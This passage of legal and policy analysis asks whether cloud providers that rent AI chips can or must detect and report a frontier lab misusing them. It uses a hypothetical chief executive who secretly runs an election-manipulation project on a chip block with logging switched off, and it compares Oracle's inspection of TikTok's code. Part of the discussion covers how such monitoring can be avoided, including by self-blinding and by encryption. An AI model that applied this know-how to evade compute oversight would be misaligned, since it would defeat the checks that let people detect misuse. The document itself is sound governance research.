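A company that can't easily report a customer to the authorities might still drop that customer if it feared being sued for continuing the service. The US Supreme Court has made such lawsuits harder to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack by the Islamic State sued social media companies for hosting the group's posts. The court ruled for the companies, holding that a defendant must consciously take part in a wrong and try to make it succeed to be liable for aiding and abetting it. The companies had given the group no special treatment, and their connection to the attack was remote.

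In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that had received far more specific warnings. Over about two years, music companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to copy music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for copying and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

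All nine justices agreed in March 2026 that Cox was not liable. Seven of them held that, in copyright cases, a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for copying. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the copying or that its service had no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable just because it knew about the copying and did little to stop it.

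Under the *Cox* rule, the hyperscaler would not be liable even if it knew exactly what the chief executive was doing, because a rented data centre has many lawful uses and the hyperscaler did not encourage her. But the rule is about copyright, and courts would more likely decide a case about a manipulated election under the broader principles in *Taamneh*.

Those principles protect the hyperscaler less than they protected Twitter. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote in a separate opinion in *Cox* that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable without wanting anyone shot. Twitter had hundreds of millions of users and no particular link to the attack, while the hyperscaler has one customer with one suspicious block of chips. If the hyperscaler's executives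 knew what the block was for and found the lab's chief executive another 10,000 chips, they would be giving her special treatment knowing the result.

A hyperscaler that only suspects a plot and treats the lab like any other customer is probably legally safe. Silence alone also doesn't violate the federal criminal law against hiding a known felony. Courts require some act of concealment, such as a misleading letter to the lab's auditors.

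Narrow liability could greatly change a hyperscaler's incentives. If it cut the owner's loss from exposure from $60 billion to $20 billion in the invented example for Anthropic's investors, the owner would expect to lose less by staying silent whenever it put the chance of a plot below 35 per cent, up from 26 per cent. Sotomayor raised the same worry about Cox, which she thought was now free to abandon its policy of responding to copyright notices.

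Corporate law pushes a little the other way. Under Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors can be personally liable if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Delaware law governs many large companies, including Amazon and Google's parent. Plaintiffs rarely win such cases, which mostly concern a company's own lawbreaking. A director of a cloud company who heard about a customer's odd chip use could reasonably reply that the cloud company had broken no law.

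A director of the lab would not have that defense if the lab were also a Delaware company. If the hyperscaler told her that the chief executive was running an unexplained project on a tenth of the lab's chips, she would have been warned about her own company, and ignoring the warning could make her liable. The hyperscaler has no duty to ask an independent director about such a project, but asking her privately would give her a legal reason to investigate.

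### Protection for the engineer

An engineer at a cloud company may want to report misuse when her employer does not. The Stored Communications Act restricts what the company can disclose, so she would need a lawyer's advice before taking its records to the police. She would also want to know whether she could lose her job for it.

The new state laws on AI do little to help an engineer who monitors power draw at a cloud company. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and she meets neither condition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are also aimed at large developers. Google and SpaceX have duties under such laws because they build Gemini and Grok, but renting chips to Anthropic adds none.

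She would therefore depend on general whistleblower laws, which differ from state to state. California protects employees who tell a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal, even if someone other than their employer did it. The main whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois protect reports about the employer's activities, policies or practices. An engineer in either state would have to argue that her company was doing wrong by continuing to serve the lab, which is difficult after *Taamneh* and *Cox*.

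Federal trade-secret law gives immunity throughout the United States to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. The lab therefore could not sue the engineer under trade-secret law for telling a prosecutor about the private model. But the immunity would not stop her employer from dismissing her, and she might not learn that the immunity exists until she had hired a lawyer.

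### What lawmakers could require

Reformers have proposed several duties for compute owners, and each must comply with the US Constitution. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines two obstacles. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. She concludes that the government can probably require compute owners to hand over facts they already record, but would have much more trouble requiring them to inspect customer content or judge a customer's intentions.

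The mildest proposal is to extend know-your-customer rules to domestic AI labs. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 for a scheme covering frontier AI, and Lu notes that Microsoft's Brad Smith has also supported the approach. Courts would probably accept it because cloud companies already collect names and payment details. Like California's section, it would reveal little about a well-known customer. It would be far more useful if every lab also had to name an independent director as its contact for questions about misuse, so that the hyperscaler knew in advance whom to ask.

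Lawmakers could also require regular reports of measurements, such as how many chips a lab used and how many of them were training or running models. Lu thinks courts would uphold this. People generally have no constitutional right to privacy in business records they let another company keep, and the government may require companies to disclose plain facts if the burden is reasonable. A regulator could compare the reports with the lab's own account of its work, though in the chief executive's case the two would match. Lu acknowledges that the facts that are easiest to collect are not always the ones that reveal danger.

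A duty to report suspected misuse would go further. Federal law already imposes a similar duty on online platforms, which must report any images of child sexual abuse they find but need not search for them. Courts have accepted this arrangement. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google had not acted as the government's agent when it scanned files, because no law had forced it to. Lu believes that the Commerce Department's draft would have been safe for the same reason, since it called for reports only about what a cloud company already knew.

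A hyperscaler can avoid such a duty by not looking for misuse. Lawmakers could close this gap by banning self-blinding, as export law does. But the more they require a company to search, the more it resembles an agent of the government. A court might then demand a warrant or throw out the evidence, and the chief executive could escape conviction because the law required the search that exposed her.

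The privacy objection would be fairly weak if the law only made the company compare its own usage records with what its investment team knew about the lab, because the company already has all of that information. The objection would be much stronger if the company had to open prompts, especially where the lab had used encryption or confidential computing to keep it out. Opening prompts would be even harder to justify because, on Lu's reading, none of the three large providers tells customers in its terms that it will monitor content for the police.

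In free-speech cases, courts are stricter when the government compels companies to state opinions than when it compels them to state facts. A cloud company would be stating a fact if it reported that 20,000 chips switched from training to inference on a certain date, but an opinion if it reported that the lab's chief executive appears to be plotting against a legislature. A law could avoid most of this problem by requiring only the measurements, the company's question to the lab and the lab's answer, and leaving investigators to draw their own conclusions.

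Lu objects most strongly to any law that would make cloud companies build a way around their own encryption. She considers this compelled speech, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and the companies have publicly promised not to build such back doors. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and no court settled the question. Other scholars reply that code that only makes a machine work is not speech. Lu's argument that a back door into every customer's data is far too broad a remedy for misuse by a few may be stronger.

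Lu's Fourth Amendment argument is also open to dispute. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting something does not by itself create a right to privacy in it. Most of the cases Lu relies on concern a person's phone, emails or files, whereas a frontier lab is a large business. Courts have allowed inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining. If governments licensed AI labs, a court might treat them similarly.

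These objections largely disappear if the law permits companies to report instead of requiring them to. Congress could add an exception to the Stored Communications Act for usage records that point to a serious crime against a government or an election. It could also protect companies that report in good faith from lawsuits, as it already does for banks. Officials could pressure cloud companies to volunteer records about political opponents, but Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the exception to very large AI customers and requiring the cloud company to notify an independent director of the lab when it reports.

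Permission to speak would not help much if a hyperscaler preferred to stay silent, as a large shareholder often would. Its employees might still speak if the law protected them. A state could extend SB 53's protection to anyone who works on a frontier lab's systems, whoever employs them, and cover reports about the lab as well as the worker's own employer. An engineer on secondment could then report a project nobody will discuss without first working out which company had broken the law.

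## Oracle as investor in TikTok and inspector of its code

American law does not require cloud companies to inspect their customers, but a contract can. Oracle hosts the US version of TikTok, the short-video app with about 170 million American users, and helps check its software for signs of abuse by ByteDance, the app's Chinese founder. Since January 2026, Oracle has also owned 15 per cent of the company it inspects. This is the closest public case to a cloud company policing a customer it partly owns.

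### From landlord to inspector

US officials feared that China's government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or to influence what they watch. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's US service, and a month later Oracle emerged as the American partner. Doubts about Oracle's independence arose before it became an investor in TikTok. Techdirt's *Oracle Doesn't Buy TikTok, But Gets A Lucrative Hosting Deal* (2020) pointed out that Oracle was only getting a customer for its data centres. Two days later, Techdirt's *The TikTok Oracle Grift* (2020) reported that insiders admitted they had gone looking for a technology company the president liked.

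ByteDance didn't sell. Instead, TikTok set up a US subsidiary to limit ByteDance's access to American data, and moved the US service into Oracle's cloud. The company later told a federal appeals court that Oracle had full access to TikTok's source code, the human-readable form of its programs, and that Oracle and the subsidiary reviewed updates written by ByteDance's engineers.

TikTok and ByteDance also negotiated a security agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers. The draft of August 2022, reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* (2024) to TikTok's Supreme Court case, shows in unusual detail how a host could inspect its tenant:

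1. ByteDance would supply all its code through a secure facility, with at least one site on Oracle's premises.
2. Oracle's engineers would examine the code with any tools they liked, and Oracle alone would decide when they had finished.
3. No update to the app on people's phones could go out until Oracle had inspected it. Updates to the software on TikTok's servers could run first, but Oracle had to inspect them within 30 days.
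4. Oracle would also test whether the algorithm that picks videos worked as its documentation described.

If Oracle found a serious security flaw, ByteDance, an independent monitor and the government would all hear of it within one business day. But Oracle would report malicious code, such as a hidden spying tool, to the government and the monitor before ByteDance knew, and could black out parts of ByteDance's copy of the report. ByteDance would have to fix problems to Oracle's satisfaction. If Oracle and TikTok's US subsidiary disagreed about whether code was safe, the subsidiary's security committee would decide, but Oracle could appeal to the government, whose decision would be final.

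The draft also protected Oracle from TikTok, its customer. TikTok would have to pay Oracle enough to do the work, and Oracle could complain to the government if it didn't. TikTok could not dismiss Oracle without the government's consent. The companies would also have to treat Oracle as an "arm's-length commercial vendor" and could not make any deal giving it shares in them or a say in how they were run.

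The government never signed the agreement, and the Justice Department (2024) argued in court that it was inadequate. The department said that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle had estimated would take three years to review. The draft allowed 180 days for the first inspection. In December 2024 the appeals court upheld a law, passed that April, that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its US business.

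### What changed in January 2026

The ban formally took effect in January 2025, and it applied to hosting companies as well as app stores. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per American user, or about $850 billion for TikTok. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) discusses the letters that the attorney general sent to Apple, Google, Oracle and others about their continued business with TikTok. For a year, Oracle hosted an app that Congress had banned, relying on the government's word that nobody would punish it.

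On 22 January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, and affiliates of its existing investors hold nearly a third. At the reported price of $14 billion for the whole business, Oracle's stake is worth $2.1 billion. Some analysts had valued the business at $40–50 billion, which would make the stake worth at least $6 billion.

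Fortune (2026) notes that the arrangement largely follows TikTok's earlier proposal and that the key difference is who owns the company. That difference matters a lot for inspection because Oracle is now an investor in the company whose code it inspects.

| | 2022 draft | 2026 joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's shares in its tenant | Forbidden | 15% |
| What Oracle may inspect | All source code, every update and the recommendation algorithm | Software updates, algorithms and data flows |
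| Who receives its findings | An independent monitor and several federal agencies | The attorney general and, if Oracle chooses, other officials |
| Other inspectors | A second code inspector, paid from money set aside in advance | Cybersecurity experts hired by the venture |
| If it finds a fault | It can hold up an app update, and the government settles disputes | Not public |
| Who can dismiss Oracle | TikTok, but only with the government's consent | Not public |

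The right-hand column comes mostly from the executive order that approved the deal, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), because neither the companies nor the government is known to have published the full security terms. The available descriptions differ somewhat on Oracle's job. The order provides for "intense monitoring" by trusted security partners. An internal TikTok memo, which Axios' *Scoop* (2025) obtained, made Oracle responsible for auditing whether the venture complies with its security terms. But in the announcement Silver Lake posted in January, the venture itself reviews the source code, "assisted by" Oracle. The difference matters because Oracle could fail the venture in an audit, but would normally report to it if it were only assisting with the review.

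TechRepublic's *EO Brings US TikTok $14B Deal Closer to Finalizing* adds that Oracle would support retraining the algorithm and developing the app. If so, Oracle may be checking work it helped to do.

### The inspection so far

Oracle is not known to have published any findings about TikTok's code, blocked an update or taken a dispute to the government. Outsiders can't tell whether the code is clean, Oracle has settled problems quietly or Oracle hasn't looked hard enough. Even under the 2022 draft, they would have learned little, because Oracle could have published security flaws only in limited circumstances. The government could have announced that the recommendation algorithm was not working as documented, but only if ByteDance had failed to fix the problem and had been given two days to comment.

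Days after the joint venture took over, some TikTok users saw their feeds fill with videos in languages they didn't speak, and others could not search for certain topics. TikTok blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre. That explanation may well be right, but censorship would also make searches for certain topics fail. Oracle was the company best placed to tell which had happened, but it would have been investigating its own equipment.

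A former ByteDance employee has made more serious allegations. He joined two investors in TikTok's competitors who had sued the president and the attorney general over the deal. Their lawyer, Ballou (2026), sets out the case in *Procedural Motions*. The former employee alleges that the venture has too few engineers to run the app without ByteDance, and that its data scientists often send the results of searches on American users' data to ByteDance staff, some of them in China. He also points out that the US app still had the same publisher and Apple identification number as TikTok's app in many other countries.

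These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly because it thinks the plaintiffs sued too late and suffered no injury of their own. According to Clearinghouse's *Case*, a database entry on the lawsuit, the judges put off ruling on that request in July, and the case was still open in November. Even if the data transfers happened, they might be allowed. The 2022 draft treated aggregated user data as protected but made exceptions for some engineering and business statistics, and the current terms may do the same. Oracle, which is supposed to monitor these data flows, has made no public statement about them.

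The government had a good opportunity to use Oracle's findings in 2026, when it considered letting federal employees install TikTok on their work phones. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded in July that the law allowed it. The opinion relied on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for the facts about security. It cited no inspection report by Oracle, which it mentioned only as an investor and as the owner of the cloud. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the guidance that had kept the app off government devices.

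### Can an owner inspect what it owns?

Oracle's double role creates a conflict of interest. A report of a serious fault could frighten users and advertisers, delay new features or revive the threat of a ban, and Oracle would now bear part of the loss. It also earns hosting fees from the company it would be reporting. Clients usually pay their own auditors, but US rules forbid an accounting firm to own shares in a company it audits. The 2022 draft applied the same principle to Oracle. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that an informed person would probably call Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX the venture's owners, although they hold only 45 per cent between them. This supported the argument that ByteDance was not in control, but it also means that Oracle is inspecting a company of which it is an owner.

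Oracle's defenders can reply that nobody else could do the job as well. Oracle runs the machines, so it can see data leaving them and stop it. The code is also very hard to learn, so an inspector replaced every year would never know it well. When TikTok fought the 2024 law, it told the court that a new team of engineers would need years to become familiar enough with the code to maintain it.

This reply is convincing about data flows but weaker about code. The 2022 draft would have given a second inspector access to the same code through the same secure facility, so the host isn't the only company that could read it. Oracle's three-year estimate also suggests that hosting a program doesn't make it quick to review.

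The other defence is that the government oversees Oracle. The executive order calls for an agreement that aligns the investors' economic incentives with the security rules. The details are not public, but such an agreement could make Oracle forfeit its shares if it hides a fault. Suppose Oracle finds one that would cut the venture's value by a fifth if it became known. Reporting it would cost Oracle $420 million of its $2.1 billion stake. Even if the penalty for hiding it were the whole stake, Oracle would expect to lose less by staying silent if it thought the chance of discovery was below 20 per cent. The penalty therefore works only if someone else is also likely to find the fault.

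The attorney general receives Oracle's information, but may not be a demanding supervisor. The president chose this deal, praised it in public and declared that it solved the security problem. A report that ByteDance still had improper access would embarrass the administration as well as the investors. Ballou also notes that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, once hosted a fundraiser for Trump at $100,000 a person. None of this proves that anyone has buried a finding, but it does mean that TikTok, Oracle and the attorney general would all prefer that Oracle find nothing wrong.

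### What an AI lab could borrow

In the scenario of the chief executive with 20,000 chips, the hyperscaler's staff don't know whether they may look, what they may look at or whom to tell. A written mandate like Oracle's could settle all three questions before anyone is under suspicion. Because the lab would agree to the mandate in advance, it could also give its consent there, which US law often requires, to the sharing of usage records with the authorities. And if the lab needed an outsider's approval to dismiss the inspector, the chief executive couldn't simply remove one who asked awkward questions.

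Oracle looks for malicious programs, but the chief executive's project contains none, so the mandate would have to cover something other than code. An inspector could check whether the lab follows its own rules, much as the 2022 draft had Oracle compare TikTok's algorithm with its documentation. It could check that logging is switched on for every model, and that every large block of chips has a stated purpose approved by someone other than its user. Neither check requires reading prompts, and the first would have exposed the chief executive's private block, where she had switched the logs off. The checks would have to be frequent, since the 30 days that Oracle would have had with TikTok's servers would cover most of her six-week project.

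The findings would also need to go to an independent director, a government agency or, better, both. TikTok's draft could rely on the US government because the worry was about a foreign company. A lab's insiders might be helping the people in government or trying to replace them, so a political appointee would be a poor choice as the only recipient.

TikTok was also easier to inspect than an AI lab would be in other ways. The suspect was known and was outside the US subsidiary, so the subsidiary's managers could, at least in principle, help the inspector. At a lab, the suspect might be the chief executive, who runs the company under inspection. Oracle also has no big video app of its own, whereas a lab would be reluctant to give a rival such as Google the kind of access that Oracle has to TikTok's code.

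TikTok accepted an inspector mainly because the alternative was losing its American business. It says it spent more than $2 billion on its protections before any law required them, while the government was threatening to force a sale. No law would close a frontier lab for refusing inspection by its cloud company. A lab might still agree to inspection to reassure customers or its own board, but it could insist on much weaker terms.

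Amazon and Google also cannot copy the rule that an inspector must own no shares, unless they sell their stakes in Anthropic. A lab could instead split the job. The compute owner would supply the usage records and keep the power to cut off the lab's access to chips. A separate firm with no stake in either company would examine the records and decide what to report, and it would be paid from money set aside in advance.
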